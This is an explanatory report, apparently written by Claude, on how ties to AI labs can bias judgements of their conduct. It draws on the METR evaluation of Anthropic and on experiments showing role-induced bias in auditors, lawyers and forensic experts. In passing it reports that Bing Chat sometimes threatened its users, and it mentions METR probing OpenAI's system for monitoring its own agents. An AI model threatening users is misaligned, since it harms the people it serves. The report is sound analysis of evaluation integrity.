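# How ties to an AI lab should affect judgements of its conduct

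## What counts as a tie to an AI lab

Frontier labs are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People often argue about whether these companies release models too early, keep their promises, or tell the public the truth. Many of the people who know enough to argue well have a tie to a lab, meaning a relationship that gives them a stake in how others judge it. They may work there or have worked there, own shares, depend on the lab for access to its models, or be married to an employee. Older professions call such situations conflicts of interest, and people in AI have begun to borrow their rules. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote this report and therefore has a tie to one of the companies discussed.

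A case from November 2026 shows the difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent about eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic was preparing to go public. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that METR had concluded the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The researcher Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, then pointed out that, according to METR's own disclosures, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

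The job talks are not evidence that the verdict is wrong. It isn't clear which verdict would have suited Anthropic, since rapid acceleration may alarm people who worry about safety and please potential investors. But readers cannot check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, as METR acknowledged in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Readers therefore have to take a good deal on trust, and the job talks are relevant to how much trust they should give.

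### Two definitions of conflict of interest

Davis and Johnston (2009), in *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions*, traced the first court case to use "conflict of interest" in roughly the modern sense to 1949 and found no ordinary English dictionary with an entry for the term before 1971. They suggest that this short history partly explains why professions still use the term differently.

One standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from a 2001 book by Michael Davis and Andrew Stark, and *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) applies it to AI research. A person has a conflict when they are in a relationship that requires them to exercise judgement on someone else's behalf and they have an interest that tends to interfere with that judgement. An interest can be "any influence, loyalty, concern, emotion, or other feature of a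 situation" that tends to make the person's judgement less reliable than it would normally be.

The other standard definition goes back to the political theorist Dennis Thompson. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 report by a committee on medical ethics, builds on his work. Thompson calls the purpose of a professional role its primary interest. For a doctor that is the patient's welfare, and for an evaluator of AI models it would be an accurate account of what the models can do and how dangerous they are. Secondary interests are the other things a person may want, such as money, promotion, recognition, or a favour for a friend, and most of them are legitimate. A conflict of interest exists when circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgement or action concerning the primary one.

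Both definitions cover the evaluator in job talks, but they differ when someone owes duties to two parties at once. A lawyer who acts for both plaintiff and defendant has a conflict of interest on Davis and Stark's account, because loyalty to each client makes her judgement for the other less reliable. The National Academies committee would call this a conflict of obligation instead, since neither client's claim is secondary. Davis and Johnston note that some professions use the wider sense. AI evaluators often owe duties to two parties. METR owed Anthropic confidentiality and owed its readers a full account, and those duties can conflict even if nobody involved wants anything for themselves.

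Thompson's definition covers conduct that Davis and Stark's seems to miss. Suppose an evaluator sees clearly that a model is dangerous but withholds the finding until a job offer arrives. The job has influenced her actions but left her judgement intact. The National Academies' wording covers actions as well as judgement, and the committee's examples of damaged integrity include failing to publish findings on time. The wording also doesn't require a client. A journalist who writes about OpenAI arguably exercises judgement on behalf of nobody in particular, but still has a primary interest in getting the story right.

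Philosophers have not settled how to define a conflict of interest. Schwab (2019), in *Defining Conflicts of Interest in Terms of Judgment*, keeps Davis's focus on threats to good judgement and broadens it as much as possible. For AI labs, a broad reading of "interest" seems right because many ties to labs are not financial. A conflict of interest is then a situation in which a tie could make someone's judgement less reliable, whether or not it does. A tie alone is not enough, so an Anthropic accountant whom nobody asks about Anthropic's conduct does not have a conflict.

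### Conflict, bias and misconduct

A conflict of interest is a fact about a person's situation. Bias is a systematic error in judgement, which a conflict may or may not cause. Misconduct is a breach of a rule or duty. The METR evaluator had a conflict because they were assessing a company while discussing a job there, and Bak-Coleman has evidence only of that. The evaluator would have been biased if the findings leaned towards what a future employer might like, perhaps without the evaluator noticing. Misconduct would have required a further act, such as softening a finding in return for an offer or hiding the talks from colleagues.

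People who are told they have a conflict of interest often take it as an accusation. The National Academies committee observed that some medical institutions had therefore switched to gentler phrases like "relationships with industry", and thought the change a mistake because it hides the risk. Lawyers are more relaxed about conflicts, which all of them face from time to time. By Davis and Johnston's account, when a lawyer has a conflict, the profession censures them only if they take the client without dealing with it.

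The committee rejected, on practical grounds, the argument an evaluator might make that readers should judge the quality of the work and ignore the job talks. Outsiders can rarely establish someone's motives, and a serious attempt would be intrusive. Most people who rely on an expert decision cannot assess it, and those who can may be able to do so only after the harm is done. Many decisions are also close calls, with decent reasons on each side. These points seem at least as true of AI evaluation as of medicine, because so much of the evidence stays inside the companies.

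Bias can also occur without a conflict of interest, as when someone with no connection to the industry is very unfair to it. A taskforce of the Association for Information Systems, a scholarly society, reviewed conflicts in its field's journals and cautioned that a conflict need not have helped or harmed anyone, because the same outcome might have occurred without it (AIS, 2026).

Many policies also divide conflicts into actual, potential and perceived. UKRI's *Declaration of interests*, guidance for reviewers from Britain's public research funder, covers any case where another role "is, could be, or is seen to be" impairing someone's judgement. The National Academies committee disliked this vocabulary because reserving "actual" conflict for people who give in to temptation confuses conflict with bias and makes other conflicts sound trivial. It also feared that talk of appearances would let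 uninformed people make indiscriminate accusations.

The labels still work if they describe situations. An evaluator who assesses Anthropic while discussing a job there has an actual conflict. An academic who owns Anthropic shares and has never commented on the company has a potential conflict, which becomes actual when a newspaper asks for their view of the company's latest model. A perceived conflict is a tie that would lower a reasonable outsider's trust, whatever its real effect. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a test for this from METR's own policy. Staff must imagine publishing the full details of a conflict and of what the conflicted person did, then consider whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Because the test assumes full disclosure, it excludes suspicions based on incomplete information,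 which partly addresses the committee's worry.

### Kinds of tie

Ties vary in strength. The National Academies committee thought undue influence more likely when the secondary interest is worth more, when the relationship is longer or closer, and when the person has more latitude in the decision. An outsider can apply those criteria only to visible ties, and many ties are not visible.

| Tie | What the person could gain or lose | Could an outsider detect it? |
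|---|---|---|
| Present job | Salary, promotion, colleagues' goodwill | Usually, from staff pages and professional profiles |
| Past job or consulting | Remaining shares, friendships, a good reference; sometimes a grievance | The job usually; the terms of leaving rarely |
| Prospective job | The offer, with its pay and shares | Almost never, unless someone discloses it |
| Shares | Money that rises and falls with the lab's value | Rarely, for a small holding |
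| Grants, donations and fees | The next payment, and perhaps colleagues' jobs | Often for the payment; seldom for the donor's own holdings |
| Free computing or model access | The ability to do the work at all | Mostly through the recipient's own disclosure |
| Family, friendship, shared home or office | A partner's income, a friend's good opinion, peace at home | A marriage or an office sometimes; a friendship hardly ever |
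| Shared ideology | Standing in a movement, consistency with past positions | Partly, from writings and memberships |
| Tie to a rival | Whatever the rival gains when the lab looks bad | As easily as the same tie to the lab itself |

Rules catch current employment more reliably than any other tie. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has a checklist with a question on whether any evaluator simultaneously works for the lab or a direct competitor. METR answered "No", which was accurate because being in talks about a job does not count as working for a lab. Bak-Coleman objects that the question also misses people who have just left a lab or just finished consulting for one. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant, and UKRI treats a reviewer as conflicted for three years after managing or supervising an applicant. AIS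 explicitly names job offers as a possible source of conflict.

Equity is part-ownership of a company, usually held as shares or options to buy them. Holders have a direct reason to want the company to prosper, and they may keep their equity after leaving the job that came with it. Few people dispute that evaluators should have none. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes this a condition of independence, and Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, recuses anyone with a financial interest in the company being evaluated.

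Opinions differ more about payment for the work. Apollo Research generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market fee, but refuses any fee that depends on the result and any separate grant from a company it evaluates. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, even though Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier labs, but it does use "significant free tokens" (the units of text by which labs meter the use of their models). Although this access isn't money, losing it would make an evaluator's work much harder. Funding can also be indirect. Bak-Coleman describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support evaluators.

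Personal ties are harder to define. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted. That is a fair standard, though the quoted statement doesn't mention housemates or partners. Some institutions ask about personal ties. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation, has its grantmakers list family, romantic partners, close friends, past employers and mentors where these might overlap with their grants. Most rules concentrate on money because, as the National Academies committee explained, it is easier to measure and regulate. The committee did not think money was more corrupting than friendship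 or ambition.

Ideology is the most contested kind of tie. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported attacks on some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Shackel, in *The Role of Intellectual Beliefs and Professional Culture*, treats beliefs and professional culture as possible sources of conflict in themselves. But everyone who judges a lab believes something about AI, so if belief alone made a conflict, no judge would be free of one. It seems better to count a belief as a tie only when it comes with a stake, such as friends, funders or a reputation that the person could lose by changing their mind. METR has a non-financial stake of this kind. It says it prototyped the idea of matching safeguards to a model's measured abilities. Many developers have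 since adopted policies built on that idea, and evaluators now assess those policies, among other things.

A tie to a lab's rival gives someone a reason to judge the lab more harshly. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, an AI company, as one of its outside assessors, and Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. He also notes that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists have a rule for the equivalent case on panels that write clinical guidelines. A relationship with the maker of a competing drug also counts as relevant, and a panelist who has one may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects.

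### Who judges labs, and what they judge

A lab's staff see the most and have the most to lose. Former staff know how decisions were made, at least until they left. Third-party evaluators, outside organisations that assess a lab's models or safety practices, see what the lab agrees to show them. Funders judge labs indirectly, by choosing which critics and evaluators to support. Most of the others who judge labs are academics, journalists and government officials, who depend heavily on these groups for information. Chan and Huamani observe that details about the technology and its risks have come mainly from the companies.

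Model releases are the most familiar thing labs are judged on. METR's *Updates* list pre-release assessments of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a three-week attempt to find weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. Labs are also judged on their safety policies, in which they commit to testing their models for severe risks and taking precautions against them. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were among the companies that had published one by February 2025. Risk reports are a lab's own account of the dangers its models pose. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Labs are judged on their lobbying and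 public statements too. Outsiders can read a speech for themselves, but much lobbying happens in private, and anyone who describes it from the inside is likely to have a tie to someone who took part.

Many academics have ties of their own, even if they look detached. Bosten and Kleinberg examined 58,687 papers on language processing from 2000 to 2024 and found that 27.65% had at least one author with a company affiliation. In 2024 the share was more than one in three. They link the rise to the field's growing need for data and computing power, which companies have and universities often lack. They strictly treat every company affiliation as a conflict, but their count surely misses other ties, because a search of author affiliations cannot pick up a grant, free tokens, a job offer or a friend at the lab.

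## How ties bias judgement

Most crudely, a tie to a lab can lead someone to lie. An employee who thinks OpenAI released a model too early might tell a journalist the opposite to keep her job. But even if an employee is honest, her job could affect her answer in several ways. If the evidence is mixed, she may give more weight to the reassuring parts. She may think hard about whether the model helps people build weapons, which the company tests for, and never ask whether the release pushed rivals to hurry. She may worry about hurting the colleagues who made the decision, or about her promotion. After some years among people who believe that early releases help society adapt, she may take that belief for granted. Or the job may not have changed her judgement at all, because she already approved of the company when she joined.

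| Mechanism | Does it need dishonesty? | Would it remain without the money? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing mixed evidence in the lab's favour | No | Yes, as long as the person has a role or a loyalty |
| Asking convenient questions | No, though people can do it on purpose | Partly, because data and habit also steer research |
| Reluctance to hurt colleagues | No, unless the person hides a conclusion | Yes |
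| Fear of losing access or a future job | Often a little, since the person may know more than they say | Yes for access, mostly no for a job |
| Absorbing a group's assumptions | No | Yes |
| Selection of people who already approve | No | Mostly, though pay affects who applies |

Psychologists and legal scholars have run good experiments on how people weigh evidence, but there is much less evidence for the mechanisms involving colleagues, access and group assumptions.

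### Reading the same file differently

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of students the file of a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. Both students in a pair knew they were reading the same testimony, police reports and maps. A Texas judge had read the file too and chosen an award of $30,560, which the students did not know. Each student privately guessed the award, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000 of it, and wrote down what they thought was a fair settlement. The pair then had half an hour to settle, with legal costs rising every five minutes. If they failed, the judge's award applied. Landeo (2014) describes the design in detail in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*.

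The researchers told some students from the start whether they were the motorcyclist or the driver, and told the others only after they had read the file and made their guesses. Students who knew their roles from the start made guesses that leaned towards their own side, took longer to settle, and more often failed to settle. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that across this series of experiments, plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as defendants'.

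Bluffing is a poor explanation for this, because the guesses were private and the researchers paid for accuracy. It also mattered whether students learned their role before or after reading, which should have made little difference if they had only become stubborn once they had something to win. According to Autor's *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), the hypothesis behind the design is that people find it easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. If that is right, an evaluator who enters job talks with Anthropic after writing down her conclusions is less likely to be biased in them than one who enters talks before opening the files, though the two might make identical conflict-of-interest disclosures.

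The size of the effect is less certain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs again settled less often when they knew their roles first, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis found it more likely than not that there was no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success, which seems generous to me for the settlement result. Their more useful finding is that students' self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of role on settlement. Settlement is also an indirect measure of judgement, since two people can disagree about a case and still settle it.

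*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) reports a larger classroom study that measured judgement directly, using data from 391 students at two leading American law schools. In groups of three, the students acted out a Supreme Court argument about insider trading in randomly assigned roles, with one speaking for the government, one for the defendant and one sitting as the judge. Afterwards everyone predicted anonymously which side would win. More than half of the students who had spoken for the government predicted that it would win, compared with less than a fifth of those who had spoken for the defendant. The share among the judges was in between. Most of the students had known their roles for 40 minutes or less.

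These students had no client and no fee, and they made their predictions after they had finished arguing, so they had nothing left to gain from believing in their side. Spamann therefore prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning". One explanation is that people who build a case for one side come to see the evidence as fitting together in that side's favour, and still see it that way after the job ends. If so, someone who spent years defending a lab's decisions might not become neutral by resigning and selling their shares.

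Spamann's measure can't identify which group was biased. The two groups differed because of a random assignment, so at least one of them must have been biased. But nobody knows the true probability that the government would have won, so one group may have been about right. Likewise, when a lab's staff and its critics disagree about whether a release was reckless, an outsider can't tell from the disagreement alone which group is biased, or whether both are.

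More information can make this bias worse. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, studied simulated negotiations in which failure to agree led to a strike. They found that background information about the dispute made the negotiators' views of a fair outcome more self-serving, perhaps because it gave each side more material to use. Lab staff have a lot of information about their lab. This doesn't necessarily make them worse judges overall, since their knowledge may help their judgement more than the bias harms it. But an insider's remark that critics "would agree if they saw what we see" is weaker evidence than it sounds, since the insider may be interpreting the extra information in the lab's favour.

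Students who act as lawyers are supposed to argue for a side, whereas an evaluator is supposed to find out the truth. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an experiment by Simon, Stenstrom and Read that comes closer to the evaluator's position. Participants investigated alleged cheating at a university, some on behalf of the university and some on behalf of the student. The experimenters told all of them to be fair and objective, but their judgements still favoured the side they were investigating for.

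### Trained professionals

Professionals might do better than students, since they have training, ethical codes and a reputation to protect. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms, though nine auditors later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five short cases in which accounting standards gave no clear answer, and decided whether the company's accounts complied with the rules. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor who was thinking of buying into the company.

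The auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and those who imagined working for the investor approved them 21% of the time. Years of experience made no difference. The gap is modest and barely statistically significant. The auditors' own views of the correct figures differed in the same direction, but not significantly. However, the manipulation was very weak, since no real client existed and nobody had to justify an answer. The auditors also had unusual reasons to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

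The strongest experiment on professionals concerns psychologists and psychiatrists who advise American courts on how dangerous sex offenders are. Researchers already knew that experts on opposing sides of real cases tended to give scores that helped whoever had hired them. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* describes an experiment by Daniel Murrie and colleagues to find out why. They offered experienced practitioners a two-day training workshop in exchange for paid consulting work for a state agency. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the experts returned weeks later, met a real attorney and all scored the same four case files, which they believed came from a large batch. The researchers had randomly assigned each expert to believe they were working for either the prosecution or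 the defence.

The 108 experts scored each offender on two standard instruments. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, and the largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size puts the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts who scored the same man. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reported that prosecution experts gave scores about three points higher on the PCL-R, a checklist for psychopathy, in the three main cases. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution score was more than six points higher in nearly a third of the pairs. Ordinary disagreement would also produce some large gaps, but about equally in both directions.

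Murrie pointed out that not every expert was biased. Palo Alto University's *What should forensic psychologists know about PCL-R training for field reliability challenges* explains that the effect was smaller on the Static-99R, which requires less subjective judgement than the PCL-R. Similarly, in AI evaluation, allegiance probably biases the results of a test with a fixed scoring rule less than it biases an overall verdict such as "catastrophic risk is low". But an evaluator still has to choose the test, and somebody has to decide what a given score means for safety.

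### Bias without payment

Auditors and courtroom experts get paid by the side they favour, which makes it hard to tell whether the money or the relationship biases their judgement. Moore and his co-authors tried to separate the two. They put 112 people into groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and gave everyone the same information about a company for sale. The agents first gave public advice on the company's value. Each agent then wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. The researchers told the agents to be as impartial as possible in this valuation and offered a $3 bonus for coming within $3 million of the estimate from a panel of accounting and finance professors, which was $14 million.

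In private, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents valued it at $9.8 million. The agents appear to have believed their own partisan advice, since they lost money by repeating it.

The researchers also varied how they paid the agents. Some received a flat $9, others earned more if their client got a better price, and a third group could receive up to $10 in further business if the client chose to give it. The pay arrangement made no significant difference to the agents' private valuations. Even agents on a flat fee, who could gain nothing by favouring their client, were biased.

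Moore and colleagues suggest an explanation from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs conflict. Someone with a bonus at stake can tell himself he took the client's side for the money, without changing what he thinks, while someone who lacks that excuse may resolve the conflict by coming to believe what he said. If this is right, an unpaid friend of a lab could be more sincerely biased than a paid consultant.

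I wouldn't conclude from this that money is harmless. The experiment split 56 agents across six combinations of role and pay, with only nine or ten people in each, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The sums were also tiny, and shares worth several years' salary may change a person's beliefs a great deal even if a few dollars don't. Payment did change what agents said in public. Only 17% of those hoping for future business simply endorsed their client's valuation, compared with about half of the other agents. Most of the changes they proposed raised a seller's valuation or lowered a buyer's, perhaps because they wanted to look useful.

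A third experiment by the same researchers also suggests that removing the financial incentive doesn't remove the bias. Every agent received a flat $9, and the sellers' agents still gave private valuations averaging $16.5 million, while the buyers' agents averaged $11.3 million. This time the researchers also varied how close the agents were to their clients. Some agents never met their clients, some sat beside them and exchanged only paperwork, and some chatted with them for a few minutes about hobbies and home towns. Closeness made no significant difference, though agents who never met their clients seemed somewhat less biased. A few minutes of small talk is not much like a friendship, so the result is weak evidence about an evaluator who has known people at a lab for ten years.

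### Why people do not notice

Agents in these experiments knew that their role might have affected them, but they were bad at estimating how much. Buyers' agents thought that their role had lowered their private valuations by about $0.13 million on average, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the professors' figure. Agents also had little sense of when they were right. In the third experiment, 57% of them bet that they had come within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% had.

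The bias blind spot, a term from work by Emily Pronin and colleagues, is the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself. The courtroom experts are an example. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, report that in follow-up surveys the experts were aware of allegiance in general but often blind to their own vulnerability. Murrie told Pacific Standard that this continued after the researchers had sent the participants their scores. Experts in the public sector thought private practitioners were at risk, older experts suspected younger ones, and newcomers suspected experienced ones.

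*Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* reports that surveys of forensic evaluators have found the same pattern, and that the evaluators named willpower and introspection as possible remedies. Introspection is unlikely to help much if the bias affects which arguments come to mind, because a person who looks inward will find reasons that seem good to her. Moral seduction theory, described in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), tries to explain why professionals often do not realise how far conflicts of interest have compromised them.

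Warnings have not worked well either. In the last two semesters, half of Spamann's students saw a message before making their predictions that reminded them they had been advocates and asked for their opinion as "a neutral, sober observer". The message had no detectable effect. Babcock and colleagues reported that people in the motorcycle case who were told about the bias expected it in their opponents but seemed to think they were immune.

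Listing the weaknesses in their own case did reduce people's bias in one experiment. Babcock and her co-authors ran the motorcycle case again with 98 business students, and asked half of them to do this before guessing the award. Plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average without the exercise, but only $4,676 more with it, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. The study was small, and the students may partly have been giving the researchers what they seemed to want, but the result fits the idea that people neglect the arguments against their side unless prompted to consider them. It also suggests that one useful test of an Anthropic employee's defence of a release is whether she first sets out the best case against it, in terms a critic would accept. A sincere assurance that her shares haven't influenced her is much weaker evidence, because the auditors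 and the courtroom experts could have given the same assurance just as sincerely.

### People who already approve

People choose whether to work at an AI lab. Someone who thinks Anthropic is making the world safer is more likely to apply there than someone who thinks it is reckless, and employees who come to think it is reckless are more likely to leave. A lab's staff could therefore approve of it far more than outsiders do, even if working there never changed anyone's opinion.

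The same difficulty affects research on lawyers and expert witnesses. Spamann notes that practising lawyers predict success for their own side too often, but also choose which side to work for. Attorneys may likewise hire experts whose views already suit them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* notes that field studies can find partiality in patterns of real cases without being able to explain it. Random assignment was so valuable in Murrie's experiment because it removed selection, and allegiance still appeared. The result does not show that selection is unimportant in real courtrooms, where both may operate.

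Selection also works through funding. Joseph Bak-Coleman, who later criticised METR's evaluation of Anthropic, co-wrote a paper about social media companies, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025). It describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds those scientists in a varied group whose methods or views suit it, and then leaves them alone. The scientists remain honest and independent, but the money helps them publish more and rise further, and some become the editors and reviewers who decide what others can publish. According to the paper, this happened in heart medicine, where drug companies funded only scientists whose methods tended to find that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective.

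Selection differs from the other mechanisms because it can bias a group's opinion without changing any member's mind. Suppose a researcher studied several labs carefully, concluded that Google DeepMind was the most responsible and then took a job there. Her salary can't have caused her conclusion, because she reached it before she had any prospect of the job, and giving up the salary wouldn't change it. Her opinion might be a good one. But if a lab mostly hires people who already approve of it, the approval of a thousand employees is much weaker evidence than the approval of a thousand strangers, because the lab would have gathered approving employees whether or not it deserved their approval. Similarly, an organisation that campaigns against AI companies will attract people who already distrust them, so its staff's agreement with one another deserves the same caution.

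### Which questions get asked

A researcher can answer every question honestly and still give a misleading picture if a company has influenced which questions she asks. The most familiar evidence that funding is associated with favourable answers comes from medicine. Bosten and Kleinberg, who counted company affiliations in language-processing papers, cite a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that synthesises medical research. The review suggests that studies with drug-company funding tend to reach results that favour the company. They also cite a study of nutrition research in which papers fully funded by industry were about seven times as likely as papers without industry funding to reach a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion. Another study found that drug trials reported positive results more often when the lead researchers had financial ties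 to the drug company.

The cause of these differences is harder to establish, because companies don't fund research at random. A company may mainly fund trials of drugs it has good reason to think will work, in which case favourable results would involve no bias. It may compare its drug with a weak alternative, or leave disappointing trials unpublished. The researchers may also interpret unclear results generously, as the auditors did. A correlation between funding and conclusions doesn't show which of these happened. Only the generous interpretation is a bias in anyone's judgement of the evidence, though a weak comparison or an unpublished trial can mislead readers just as badly.

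Bak-Coleman and his co-authors give examples from technology companies of how this can happen without fraud. In one internal study, Meta researchers looking for benefits to users' well-being counted a result as significant if it would arise by chance less than 10% of the time. A collaboration between Meta and academics, which looked for harms to democracy around the 2020 American election, used a stricter standard that corrected for the number of comparisons. It found that people who left the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump, a result that wasn't significant by its own standard but would have been by the looser one. This doesn't prove that anyone chose a standard to suit Meta, since correcting for many comparisons is good practice and different teams ran the studies. But a reader who saw only the conclusions would get a more favourable picture of the platform than if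 both studies had used the same standard.

In another example, Twitter, now X, studied whether notes written by users could slow the spread of false posts. The researchers measured how much sharing fell after a note appeared and found a useful effect, but most of the sharing had happened before the note appeared. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that the researchers would have reached a very different conclusion if they had measured total sharing.

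Some questions are never studied. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children. They also said that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect certain sensitive data, including data about children using its virtual-reality headsets. Meta replied that any deletion of data would have been to protect minors' privacy. If the lawyers did give that advice, the researchers could truthfully have said that they had no evidence of harm to those children.

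AI research has similar gaps. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot announced in February 2023 that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, so outside researchers learned little from the incident. The paper also argues that researchers neglect harms that are hard to measure. A lab can score a model on a benchmark in an afternoon, but the model's effect on society may take years to study. This bias would exist without any company money, but it benefits companies whose products do well on benchmarks.

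Casper and his co-authors also examined who wrote a 2024 article that urged policymakers to demand strong evidence before committing to major AI regulation. Five of its seventeen authors, including a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies, had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. Readers should have known about these ties, but they are only weak evidence that the ties produced the argument, since the other twelve authors signed the same text. Casper's team was arguing for the opposite policy, so they had their own reason to treat the affiliations as significant.

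### Colleagues, access and shared assumptions

Friendship and fear are plausible sources of bias, but they are hard to study. Moore and his co-authors observe that auditors know their clients personally and understand how an unfavourable report would affect them, while the investors who rely on the report are strangers. A penalty for a poor audit is also more distant and less likely than an awkward meeting next week. Similarly, an evaluator who calls a lab's safety work poor may have lunch with the people who did it, while the members of the public who would benefit from her candour are strangers. According to *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, an expert hired by one side may also start to feel like part of its team, even when the job requires independence.

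Fear of losing access is different because it can keep people quiet about things they clearly see. Social media researchers have had reason to feel it. In the mid-2010s most platforms gave academics broad access to data, but they have since withdrawn much of it. Bak-Coleman and his co-authors write that researchers who still have access may hesitate to publish work based on data they collected in other ways. X told some researchers to delete the data they held or pay $42,000 a month. Even a friendly arrangement can limit what researchers find. In a project on teenagers' well-being, Meta is giving data to four selected research teams but does not let them request the specific posts the teenagers saw.

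Fear for a job works in much the same way. Bak-Coleman's paper mentions Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who said in 2020 that Google had fired her over a paper about problems with large language models. A case like that could make other employees more cautious, but nobody can count the papers that people decided not to write. This makes the effect of fear hard to compare with the effects of the other mechanisms, such as slanted valuations, which experimenters can measure.

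The effect of shared assumptions is even harder to establish. Casper and his co-authors cite an analysis by Birhane and colleagues of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019. The papers overwhelmingly expressed values related to how well systems perform, and rarely mentioned users' rights or ethical principles. Someone who learns the field by reading such papers might come to see a more capable model as obviously good. But people who already care about performance may also be more likely to go into machine learning, and counting the values in papers cannot distinguish these two effects. A lab's staff could also absorb assumptions that count against their employer. A new employee whose colleagues all think that AI might destroy the world may come to believe it as uncritically as she believes that the company means well.

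### How far this carries over to AI labs

The experiments resemble the situation of people who judge AI labs. The evidence about whether a lab is careful enough is large, mixed and open to interpretation, and roles seem to matter most when evidence is like this. The auditors and forensic psychologists were biased despite their expertise, and I see no reason to expect that expertise would protect AI researchers. A person doesn't need to be dishonest or own shares to be biased. The bias also ran in both directions, since prosecution experts scored offenders higher and defence experts scored them lower, just as sellers' agents overvalued the company and buyers' agents undervalued it. So the findings also apply to someone who works for a rival of the lab, or whose standing among friends depends on being one of its critics.

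These studies don't establish how large the bias would be at an AI lab. Auditors were eight percentage points more likely to approve a client's accounts, but that figure can't be applied to an OpenAI employee's judgement of a release. Participants in laboratory experiments spent minutes or hours in their roles, while AI lab staff spend years in theirs. The longer exposure could strengthen the bias, or it could give people time to discover that their employer is sometimes wrong. Spamann's students were no more biased after five days in a role than after half an hour, although they weren't randomly assigned to the longer or shorter period. The financial stakes at an AI lab can also be far larger than the few dollars that Moore and his co-authors paid.

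Roles at a lab also bias people in less predictable directions than roles in a lawsuit, where a lawyer has one client and an opponent. A lab may employ people specifically to find dangerous behaviour in its models, and their role could lead them to see danger where there is little. Other staff may want their employer to slow down, and could exaggerate a risk to win an internal argument. The direction of bias depends on what a person does at the lab and on the question being judged, so knowing only that someone works at Anthropic isn't enough to predict it.

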